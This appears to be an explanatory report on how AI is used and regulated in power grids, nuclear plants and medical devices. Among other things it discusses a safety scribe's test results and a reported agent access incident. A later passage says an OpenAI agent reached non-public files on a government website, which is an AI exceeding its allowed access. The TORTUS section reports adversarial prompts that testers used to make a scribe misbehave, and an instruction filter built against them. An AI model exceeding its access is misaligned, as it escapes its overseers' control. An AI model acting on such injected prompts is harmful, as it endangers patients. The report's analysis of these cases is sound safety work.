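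An open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download and run, leaves the operator least dependent on a supplier. The developer cannot alter or withdraw a copy on the operator's own computers, and the copy keeps working if the internet fails. However, the operator has to pay for hardware, and the model may be less capable. The operator also takes on work that a hosting company would otherwise do, such as watching for newly discovered flaws and installing fixes. The training data often remain secret. If 20 utilities run their own copies of the same model, an outage at one does not stop the others, but they all make the same mistakes.

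## Electricity grids and nuclear plants

Grid operators have used computers for decades to forecast demand and schedule power plants, so AI usually replaces one step in an existing program. The tasks suit different methods because their time limits and available data differ. Nuclear plants supply the same grid, but a separate regulator approves their safety systems under much stricter rules.

### AI methods for each grid task

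*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reviews how US electricity companies use AI and which products they can buy. The study comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. The table sorts the main uses by task.

| Task | AI methods in use or under study | What usually stays conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Protection: disconnecting faulty equipment | Image recognition that finds damaged parts; classifiers that locate a fault | The relay that opens the circuit |
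| Balancing: matching supply to demand | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine from decision trees and neural networks | The automatic control that adjusts power plants every few seconds |
| Dispatch: setting each plant's output | Neural networks that imitate a slower cost calculation | The check against line and voltage limits |
| Planning: maintenance, outages and new connections | Models that predict equipment failures; language models that read reports and look up manuals | The engineering simulation and the final decision |

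A relay with 2 to 5 milliseconds to act compares its measurements with a fixed rule, and AI could add little in that time except uncertainty. AI is more useful before a fault, when it can spot a cracked insulator in a drone photograph, and afterwards, when it can show a repair crew where to look on a long line. Some developers also want to let AI change the relays' settings as the grid changes.

The choice of method also depends on how many past faults a utility has recorded. If it has plenty of labelled examples, it can train a classifier. If it has seen only a dozen transformers fail, it may have to train a model on normal readings and have it flag anything unusual. Someone then has to work out whether the unusual reading comes from a fault or a broken sensor. A dip in voltage and frequency is probably real if it appears across the whole system, but may not be if it appears at only one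 sensor.

The presentation *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026) shows how such a classifier can fail. Dziho works for Texas RE, which monitors compliance with reliability standards in Texas. He or she trained a model to recognise points on a small test grid where the voltage was at risk. The model classified 38 of 45 points correctly (84%) but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from 8% to 47%. SIL 1, the least strict level, allows a protection function to fail in at most one emergency in ten. Dziho offers the model only as a teaching example, and an ordinary power-flow calculation had already supplied the correct answers.

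Forecasting is the most established use, because operators have years of hourly records and can check each forecast against the actual result within a day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT expects machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and give operators faster recommendations. In another of Dziho's examples, a simple model predicted hourly demand in Texas with an average error of 480 megawatts, when peak demand was 70,000 to 85,000 megawatts. But the model had no weather data, so its largest errors would probably come during a cold snap, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

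Grid planning allows enough time to use language models. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage reports and relates them to weather and grid data. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, is working with Hitachi and Nvidia on software to speed up studies of how new power plants would affect the grid. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the Pool hopes to cut that by up to 80%, to about four or five months. Applicants can still choose the conventional study, which gives engineers results to compare with the AI's.

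### Limits on the choice of model

Stewart and colleagues argue that an AI model for the grid has to be consistent with the physics of electricity. The US grid runs at 60 hertz, and a fall of 0.2 hertz is a major event. A general-purpose anomaly detector may classify that fall as noise because it is a change of only a third of one percent. Engineers can build physical limits into the model, which takes more computing, or check its output afterwards. If the output fails the check, the calculation has to start again, and the operator may not have time for that.

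Grid data arrive at different rates. Some sensors report 30 times a second, the main control system about every 4 seconds, and weather stations perhaps every 5 minutes, so one weather reading has to be matched with 9,000 readings from the fastest sensors. Developers often fill gaps with simulated data, but simulation errors can add up to about 10%. If a model trained on such data schedules 950 megawatts on a line with a 1,000-megawatt limit, the true flow could be 1,045 megawatts.

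Data delays also limit the choice of AI model. If a battery has to respond within one second but its data take five seconds to reach a distant server, the computation has to move closer to the battery, where the hardware may support only a small model.

### Which uses could do the most harm

Stewart and colleagues rated uses of AI by how much harm would follow if someone manipulated the model or its data. They also rated the cost of doing without AI, since slow manual work can prolong an outage. Three uses appear in both sets of ratings:

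| Use | Harm if the AI is compromised | Cost of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these ratings, the case for autonomous control is weak because its potential harm is the greatest and its benefit is only moderate. Fault-finding looks like a better investment, particularly since a crew can confirm the fault's location before touching anything.

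The ratings are judgements about severity and do not include probability. They are based on a list of ten kinds of attack on machine learning, so they reflect the risk from intruders more than the risk from honest mistakes. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the same use could be rated moderate at one company and high at another. They want fallbacks and manual alternatives for the most dangerous uses, but accept more automation for customers' energy reports.

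Cutting the power can also be the safer choice. California utilities disconnect lines in dry, windy weather so that a damaged wire doesn't start a wildfire, and an AI that detects a high fire risk could trigger the same response. Stewart and colleagues would have such systems prefer a temporary outage to a fire, serious injury or death. That is sensible for an hour-long outage, but one that lasts for days can kill people who depend on medical equipment, so the AI's designer needs to limit how long the system can leave the power off, and for whom.

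### Keeping a neural network within the grid's limits

Dispatch shows why small errors matter. Operators solve a problem called optimal power flow, which in simplified form is:

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = D and |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ its cost per unit, D the total demand, fₗ the flow on line l and Fₗ that line's limit. A full version also includes voltages and takes much longer to solve. A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases produces an answer almost at once.

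Suppose a city needs 600 megawatts. A distant plant charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 400 megawatts. A plant in the city charges $50. The best schedule takes 400 megawatts from the distant plant and 200 from the local one, and costs $18,000 an hour. A neural network that overestimates the distant plant's share by 3% might propose 412 and 188 megawatts instead. That schedule meets the demand and costs $360 an hour less, but it overloads the line. Such errors are typical because the cheapest schedule usually runs some line or plant at its limit, where even a slight error can exceed it.

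In 2020 Andreas Venzke and colleagues published a way to calculate the worst violation that such a neural network could produce for any demand within a given range. They tested it on model grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times larger than the worst violation they found by testing samples. The worst errors occurred at the edges of the demand range used in training, and training on a wider range than the network would meet in use reduced them. The method would have to scale to thousands of buses to cover a real regional grid.

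When there is time, it is simpler for operators to let the network propose a schedule and have a conventional program check it. In the example, the program would detect that 412 megawatts exceeds 400 and shift 12 megawatts to the local plant. Proof in advance matters more when the AI must act before anything can recalculate its answer.

If voltage stays low after a fault, the grid operator's automatic emergency controls disconnect some customers to maintain supply to the rest. A recovery rule common in research on emergency control requires voltage to reach 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. Conventional schemes often disconnect more customers than necessary, and reinforcement learning could reduce the number.

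Thanh Long Vu and colleagues published a safer version in 2021 and tested it on a simulated grid with 39 buses. During training, the controller's penalty grows without limit as the voltage approaches the edge of the safe range, so it learns to keep the voltage away from that edge. It also coped with faults that had not appeared in training. However, a training penalty cannot block a bad action once the controller is in service, as a shield can.

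### Language models for grid engineers

Language models are too slow for emergency control, but they can run an engineer's simulation software. In 2024, Mengshuo Jia, Zeyu Cui and Gabriela Hug described a group of language model agents that looked up the software's manuals, wrote the commands and corrected them after error messages. In tests on 69 tasks across two simulation programs, the agents succeeded in 93% of attempts with one program and 97% with the other. Each simulation took about 30 seconds. Without this setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview completed fewer than 30% of the complex tasks.

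Today's models would probably do much better unaided, but their remaining errors could still be hard to catch. An engineer will notice if a simulation crashes, but one with the wrong line limit can run normally and produce convincing results for a different problem from the one intended.

EnergyGPT instead puts knowledge of the field into the model itself. Amal Chebbi and Babajide Kolade introduced it in 2025, having fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on selected texts about energy. It did better than the original model on most of their energy tasks. That is good evidence that fine-tuning added knowledge, but not that EnergyGPT is accurate enough for a control room, where an operator also needs today's line limits and switch positions.

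Utilities already use language models with retrieval. According to Stewart and colleagues, Southern California Edison has a chatbot that answers questions from the engineers who run its communications network, using the company's manuals and data. The researchers recommend strict validation of the chatbot's answers, since wrong technical guidance could have serious consequences.

### NERC and the operator's final say

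The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the US grid and much of Canada's. In November 2024 it published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time control room operations. NERC drew on a survey of operators and said that an operator should have the final input into decisions. The paper is advisory and does not change the mandatory standards.

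Its position fits existing practice, in which NERC-certified operators make the decisions. It is workable for a dispatch schedule or a planned outage. For a voltage emergency that lasts half a second, the operator must give final input beforehand, by deciding whether to switch on the automatic system and what limits to set. Even when there is time for final approval, automation bias makes it a weak check on rare errors.

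Since then, NERC's most urgent AI-related work has concerned AI's electricity use. Data centres can disconnect from the grid all at once when a fault disturbs their supply, as about 1,500 megawatts of them did in Virginia in July 2024. The N-1 rule prepares a grid to lose a large power plant but doesn't cover losing dozens of large customers in the same second. NERC (2026) reported that planning studies had failed to predict such losses. NERC issued recommendations in September 2025, then a stronger alert setting out "Essential Actions" for the industry. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes further voluntary guidance from May 2026.

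NERC also reviewed its cybersecurity standards in 2025. Its vice president Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". Dziho advises companies to fit AI into the existing NERC standards, which makes someone responsible for access and software changes. But those standards contain no test of whether a model's advice is good. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector and no standard way to test whether a model is safe for the grid. They expect regulation to keep falling behind.

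### New York asks utilities what they use

Some state regulators have begun by finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. The order (Case 26-M-0552), quoted in Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, requires them to describe the AI in each system, "the functional objective of the system, and the level of human oversight". A second report must set out their rules for testing, human oversight, overriding the AI and protecting data. Both reports were due on 16 November unless the commission granted an extension.

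The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must state whether a system uses generative AI or older machine learning. It also describes the reports as twice-yearly, as the commission's chair, Rory Christian, announced, but Ampyx Cyber points out that the order requires only the first two filings. Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the commission's staff, called it "step zero" and plans to propose that utilities keep the list up to date.

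An inventory that is correct in November could be wrong by January if a supplier adds an AI agent to existing software and the utility doesn't update the inventory. Ampyx Cyber gives the example of an OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice, and a utility will usually know less about a supplier's agent than the supplier does.

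New York's approach has an advantage over the draft EU guidelines, which leave most grid forecasting outside the high-risk category. A utility in New York must list its forecasting tool whether or not anyone considers it a safety component. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that companies use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and most of these uses would probably fall outside a rule limited to direct protection. However, the list will not improve safety unless the commission acts on it. Arizona opened a similar inquiry in March 2026 and held a workshop in October.

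### How nuclear regulators approach AI

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles for AI. The regulators ask developers to start by considering what would happen if the AI failed and how much it can do without a person. An AI that moves control rods therefore needs far more scrutiny than one that sorts maintenance records. The regulators expect established nuclear engineering principles to apply as far as possible, with added attention to human factors and to managing the model throughout its life. The joint principles are not binding and create no separate licence for AI.

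The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategy in 2023. Its scale of autonomy runs from level 1, where AI informs human decisions, to level 4, where AI decides without human involvement. In 2024 a contractor reviewed the NRC's guidance for places where it doesn't fit AI, for instance because it assumes that a person does the work. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. The order is about speed rather than AI, but it gives applicants and reviewers a reason to use AI for paperwork.

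### What a reactor protection system has to satisfy

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a limit. US design rules require it to keep working after any single failure, to be testable, and to go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or a connection. It must also be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault there cannot disable it.

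Many reactors have four measurement channels and shut down when any two detect a problem. If each channel misses one emergency in 1,000 and the channels fail independently, at least three of the four will miss the same emergency about four times in a billion. If all four run the same neural network, a gap in its training data may affect them all. In the worst case, the system then misses one emergency in 1,000, as if it had a single channel. Conventional software has the same weakness, so regulators ask for a different kind of backup, but identifying what the shared flaw might be is much harder with a learned model.

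The UK regulator expects evidence that the developers of safety software worked to a high standard and that independent checks of the finished product support their claims. For a learned model, most of this evidence would have to come from testing. Showing that the model meets a target of one failure in 10,000 emergencies would take about 30,000 varied simulated emergencies without a failure.

The best argument for using AI to trigger reactor shutdowns is that it might recognise a developing accident from a combination of readings before any one of them crosses its limit. It might also avoid needless shutdowns, each of which removes a large power plant from the grid. But an operator can get most of this benefit from an AI that gives early warning and leaves the conventional shutdown system unchanged. Comparing a pressure reading with a limit is so simple that a neural network would have to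 perform far better to justify the extra work of proving it safe.

### Language models and shutdown code

A language model can also write conventional code for the protection system. A 2024 study used GPT-4 to write reactor shutdown code. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its mistakes are mainly of historical interest, but the approach is still relevant because the finished system contains no AI.

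Suppose a model writes code that shuts a reactor down when two of four pressure readings are too high. If a sensor fails, the code might record its pressure as zero, which counts as safe. Tests with four working sensors would not reveal the mistake. But each sensor can only be normal, high or failed, so engineers can test all 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

Projects since then have used language models to work with documents rather than to protect reactors. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use generative AI to search technical records. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts engineering and safety reports for licence applications. Such a tool cannot stop a reactor from shutting down, but engineers may build a wrong limit into the protection system if the tool copies it into a safety analysis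 and reviewers miss it.

### Gaps in the evidence

Reported benefits often rest on estimates of what would have happened without the AI. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that AI at Entergy Louisiana prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power, or about 90 minutes per outage. They present this as an example of AI controlling the grid automatically, but part of the work was predicting which transformers would fail and sending crews to replace them. Because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen, the company would have to compare similar districts with and without the AI to measure the benefit.

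Errors are even harder to count. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without such records, an investigator cannot tell whether bad advice from an AI contributed to an outage, so the absence of reported AI accidents is weak evidence of safety. In its order, New York asks utilities how they test and override their AI, but the passages Ampyx Cyber published include no question about how often the AI is wrong.

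International surveys have a similar limit. CIGRE, an association of power engineers, collected answers from 26 countries on where grid companies use AI or are considering it, and what holds them back. The answers show how far adoption has spread, but a company can be satisfied with a tool it has never used in a serious emergency. The technical studies do include emergencies, but they simulate them on grids of 39 or 300 buses, using faults the researchers chose.

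Nuclear power has decades of operating records, but they come from conventional protection systems. The recorded rates of pump failures and needless reactor shutdowns would help engineers design tests for an AI, but engineers could not estimate from these records how often the AI itself would fail.

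## Medical devices and clinical language models

Companies that make medical AI usually need a regulator's permission to sell it, whereas grid operators mostly decide for themselves which AI to use. In the United States, the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 devices that contain AI, none of which used a language model as of September 2026. Doctors and patients still use language models every day, because the law regulates products by their purpose and most of these models have no official medical purpose.

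### Intended use and risk class

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Some software is exempt, such as software that gives advice clinicians can review. EU law has a similar test that also includes monitoring and prediction. Regulators judge the maker's intention mainly from the label, instructions and advertising.

Two products from Dexcom, a glucose sensor maker, show the effect. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that turns a user's readings into wellness tips. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission, MedTech Dive reports. The company's newer Glucose Health Program also interprets sensor data, but its stated purpose includes helping to screen for type 2 diabetes, according to FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). A product with that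 purpose would normally need FDA authorization.

Intended use also affects how much evidence a device needs. For example, if software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays only moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue, the radiologist still reads the ones it misses in the usual order. But a missed case may go untreated if the software decides which X-rays no radiologist needs to see.

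| Class | Which software it covers | Evidence needed before sale |
|---|---|---|
| US class I | Low risk | Usually no FDA review |
| US class II | Moderate risk, including most AI that reads scans | Usually proof that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale |
| US class III | High risk, such as control of life support | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from trials |
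| EU class I | Medical software outside the higher classes | The manufacturer's own assessment |
| EU class IIa | Informs diagnosis or treatment, or monitors the body | Clinical evaluation and technical file, checked by an independent body |
| EU class IIb | The same, where an error could cause serious deterioration or needless surgery, or where a change in vital signs means immediate danger | The same, with closer checks |
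| EU class III | An error could cause death or irreversible harm | A full review by the independent body, usually including a clinical study |

The European rules are stricter about software that advises. An error in a diagnosis can often cause serious harm, so a diagnostic tool can easily reach class IIb, whereas its US equivalent may only have to match an older product. (The EU may change these classes when it revises its device rules.)

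Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September. The route for products similar to an existing one, which usually requires no new clinical trial, accounted for 1,553 of them (96%). Another 40 used the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and only 21 went through the full approval process for high-risk devices. Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices and cardiology for 154. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found that image analysis is still the most common use, though its share has recently fallen.

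The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it could omit a device that uses a language model. However, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI. In Europe, by contrast, a German assistant for doctors called Prof. Valmed obtained EU class IIb certification in 2025. It combines a language model with retrieval from medical documents.

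### Why language models are harder to approve

The collapsed-lung software has one task, and each answer is either right or wrong. If it finds 276 of 300 collapsed lungs in a test, its true detection rate is probably between 88% and 95%. A second test on healthy lungs measures its false alarm rate. The FDA can compare both rates with those of an older product.

A language model that answers questions about medicines has no such short list of outcomes. If its developer considered only 100 conditions, 50 drugs and 20 kinds of patient, there would be 100,000 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would produce 30 million answers, and an expert who spent a minute checking each answer would need about 250 working years.

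In a passage quoted by DHInsights, the FDA also expresses doubts about applying tests designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" to generative AI. Developers can avoid much of the problem by limiting what the product can do. A model that only chooses one of 40 approved answers to a patient's question is in effect a classifier, and its developer can test it like one, but it can't help with questions those answers don't cover.

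### The FDA's proposals

The FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2024 to discuss how to manage devices that use generative AI, from design to withdrawal. A second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with mental health. Covington notes that many companies expected draft guidance next, but the agency published its August 2026 discussion paper instead.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts uses of generative AI by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It describes four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Explaining what a blood pressure drug does would be at the lowest level, and changing the dose without asking anyone would be at the highest. Covington points out that the paper doesn't connect this scheme to existing device classes or identify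 which uses of generative AI count as devices.

The FDA is considering an approach to testing the software that is modelled on how doctors qualify. The software would first answer standard questions that test its knowledge and safety. It would then be tested under more realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. Other options include actors playing patients, clinicians reviewing its answers, and trials.

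Comparing language models with doctors is useful but has limits. An exam samples a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners assume that someone who passes can also do many simpler things not on the exam. But a language model can answer a specialist's question and then overlook an allergy on the first line of the record. A model's mistake can also harm more patients than a bad doctor could, because every copy of the model makes it. Shadow deployment is the most promising of the ideas, because it uses real questions without exposing patients to the answers.

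Lenz raises the more basic objection that the paper doesn't explain how to write design requirements for software whose output varies. A test needs a pass mark, and manufacturers normally derive it from those requirements.

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The groups are right about the model itself,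 which no hospital can inspect, but a hospital still decides who uses the tool and how much time they have to check it.

### Patients already using unapproved devices

Some Americans will use medical language models before the FDA has judged whether they work. In a pilot called TEMPO, the agency does not enforce its authorization requirement for participating companies that offer devices to Medicare patients with certain chronic conditions. It plans to select up to 40 companies and had selected four by 21 August, two of which use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Limbic's voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to people with significant depression or anxiety, and Cadence Solutions' software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication.

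The companies must report data from real use, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually. The pilot addresses a real difficulty, since nobody can collect evidence of how a product performs in ordinary care until it is used there. But severe depression is a risky condition to start with, because a wrong reply to someone who is suicidal could cause irreversible harm.

Other companies are following the normal regulatory route. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. The FDA has given these tools "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with its reviewers but is not an authorization.

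### Safeguards adapted to clinical text

Drug companies have to report suspected side effects to regulators, often after translating a doctor's account from another language. In 2024 Joe Hakim and colleagues described a language model that translates Japanese reports into English, with safeguards built for this task. One rejects documents that don't look like side-effect reports. Another uses dictionaries to compare the drugs and reactions in the translation with those in the original. A third marks words the model was uncertain about for a reviewer to check.

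If a translation replaces Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid, with Losec, which reduces stomach acid, the dictionary check catches the error however confident the model was, because Losec does not appear in the original. If the patient took both drugs and the model swaps them, the check misses the error because both names appear in both texts. The uncertainty marks might help, but only if the model was unsure. Hakim and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept, and it suits tasks where the source document already contains the right answer.

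**Clinical guidelines.** Simone Kresevic and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 on questions about treating hepatitis C. It answered 43% correctly without the official guidelines and 67% with them. Accuracy rose to 99% after the researchers cleaned up the documents, rewrote the tables as text and improved the model's instructions. Much of the gain came from preparing the documents, which someone has to do again for each new edition. The test also covered only one disease with clear guidelines, whereas a patient with hepatitis C, kidney failure and a new pregnancy may fall under three guidelines that disagree.

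VeriFact, which Philip Chung and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2025, checks summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. It splits a summary into single statements, such as "the patient received warfarin", searches the patient's record for relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether those passages support each statement. On 13,290 statements about 100 patients, its verdicts matched the clinicians' agreed verdict up to 92.7% of the time. Two clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time.

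That is impressive, but it also shows how uncertain the standard for judging VeriFact is. A checker that is wrong about 7% of statements will make three or four errors in a 50-statement summary. VeriFact also checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect that an allergy is missing.

### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices and the agency learns where its rules don't suit them. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applications. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that devices based on language models may start to act outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards. It also warns against treating human oversight as a fixed protection.

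The most detailed results come from TORTUS, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is on the British market as a class I device, so its manufacturer certified it without an outside assessment. The company ran the tests itself and describes them in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

TORTUS has two safeguards. An evidence check compares each piece of the note with the transcript and with anything the clinician typed, then removes or rewrites unsupported text. An instruction filter blocks typed requests outside the product's purpose, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. The company measured how many notes contained unsupported text that could affect care. In one such note, the program wrote that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, though nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who believed it might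 rule out a lung disease too early.

| Safeguards switched on | Notes with such text, simulated consultations | Notes with such text, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Evidence check only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The instruction filter helped in the simulations, where the testers had added a prompt to every consultation to make the program misbehave. It had no significant effect in real consultations, because clinicians rarely enter such prompts. The evidence check helped in both. Even so, a doctor with 30 consultations a day would get five or six notes with unsupported text that could affect care, and would have to find that text.

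The company used GPT-5.2 to decide which unsupported text could affect care, and reports no comparison with clinicians' verdicts on the same notes. The measurement and the evidence check also both test for text without support in the transcript, so they could miss the same errors. If the speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the note will agree with the transcript and pass. The company left omissions out of the study to keep the analysis manageable.

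TORTUS suggests that intended purpose alone may not be enough to classify AI scribes, because a scribe that invents a diagnosis has influenced care whatever its stated purpose. This conclusion is awkward for the whole system of device classes. The agency regards inventions and omissions as risks for the manufacturer to control, while a feature deliberately designed to support decisions may change the product's purpose and class. The agency's position is easier to apply, since every language model sometimes makes things up. But no outside body checks whether manufacturers of class I devices are controlling the risk, a gap that TORTUS also acknowledges.

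### Benchmarks and a trial in live care

Medical exams were once the usual test for clinical language models, but they don't measure harm. In December 2025 David Wu and colleagues published NOHARM, a benchmark based on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers compared the recommendations of 31 models with these ratings.

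The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases. Omissions made up 77% of the harmful errors across all the models, so a filter that only checks for dangerous statements would miss most of these errors. The best models scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors. Scores on other benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, is broader and contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation, which add points for useful content and deduct points for harmful content. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. The average score can hide dangerous answers, because an answer may earn enough points for clarity and completeness to offset one dangerous sentence. Models have improved a great deal since both benchmarks appeared, and the ranking of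 error types in NOHARM may have changed.

OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran the largest test of a language model in live care, a 2025 study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Their tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the record while the clinician worked. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red alerts but could overrule them. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

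This is better evidence than any benchmark provides, because it comes from ordinary clinicians treating real patients. The tool's design probably helped, because it checks a decision the clinician has already made instead of proposing one first. It is less clear whether the patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial would need follow-up answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. OpenAI helped run this study of its own model, so an independent replication would be useful.

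### Alarms and insulin pumps

Devices that continuously monitor or treat patients use different methods from systems that write documents. Their inputs are mostly numbers, such as heart rate or blood glucose, and their output is an alarm or a dose. Small statistical models and conventional controllers can compute these outputs, and engineers can test them over the whole range of inputs.

| Task | Time available | Usual method | Main protection |
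|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a clinical note | Minutes to hours | Language model | Check against the transcript, review by the clinician |
| Warning of sepsis | Minutes to hours | Risk score from vital signs and laboratory results | Assessment by a nurse or doctor |
| Detecting a dangerous heart rhythm | Seconds | Signal processing, sometimes a small neural network | Loud alarm that stays on until someone responds |
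| Adjusting insulin | About five minutes | Controller with a model of the body | Dose limits and automatic suspension |

**Sepsis alerts.** Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis score from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The score raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total.

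Results for another system, TREWS, were better. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five US hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody had. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not assign them at random, and a ward that responds quickly to alerts may also be better staffed.

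A language model could add information from nurses' notes, such as "seems confused since lunch", and there is enough time to run one. The hospital would first have to show that the model reduces the false alarms, because adding a longer explanation to each of seven false alarms would only create more to read.

In closed-loop insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the insulin pump. One common system, Control-IQ, predicts glucose half an hour ahead and stops the background insulin if the predicted level is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If the predicted level is above 180, it can give an extra dose of 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour.

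Suppose a patient's glucose is 180, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. The calculated dose is (180 − 100) ÷ 40 = 2 units. If 2 units from an earlier injection have yet to take effect, the right dose is zero. A controller that ignored them would give 2 more, and the 4 units together would lower glucose to 180 − 4 × 40 = 20, which can kill. Nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body, so the controller has to track how much is still active, and the cautious 60% leaves room for error.

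A language model can easily answer within five minutes, but an insulin pump's controller also has to run on a small battery without an internet connection and give the same dose every time for the same readings. A short formula can do that, and engineers can test it in simulation on thousands of virtual patients. It might be reasonable to use a language model to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal from a photograph, provided that the pump's limits also apply to the resulting dose.

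The evidence for these systems is unusually good. In a 2019 trial, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ or to a pump without automatic control. After six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time in the healthy glucose range, up from 61%, while the other group stayed at 59%. No one had severely low blood sugar, though one person in the Control-IQ group developed a dangerous lack of insulin when the pump's tubing failed. The FDA had put the first such system in class III in 2016, but later in 2019 it placed controllers of this type in class II and set specific requirements for a safe product, which it could do because the task was narrow.

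### Chatbots sold as general products

General chatbots are probably the most widely used medical AI, although none is a medical device. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. It also launched ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records, and said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under the intended-use test, that statement helps keep the product from being classed as a medical device.

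People who want the FDA to intervene argue that the danger of chatbots depends on how people use them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. At the FDA's 2025 advisory meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

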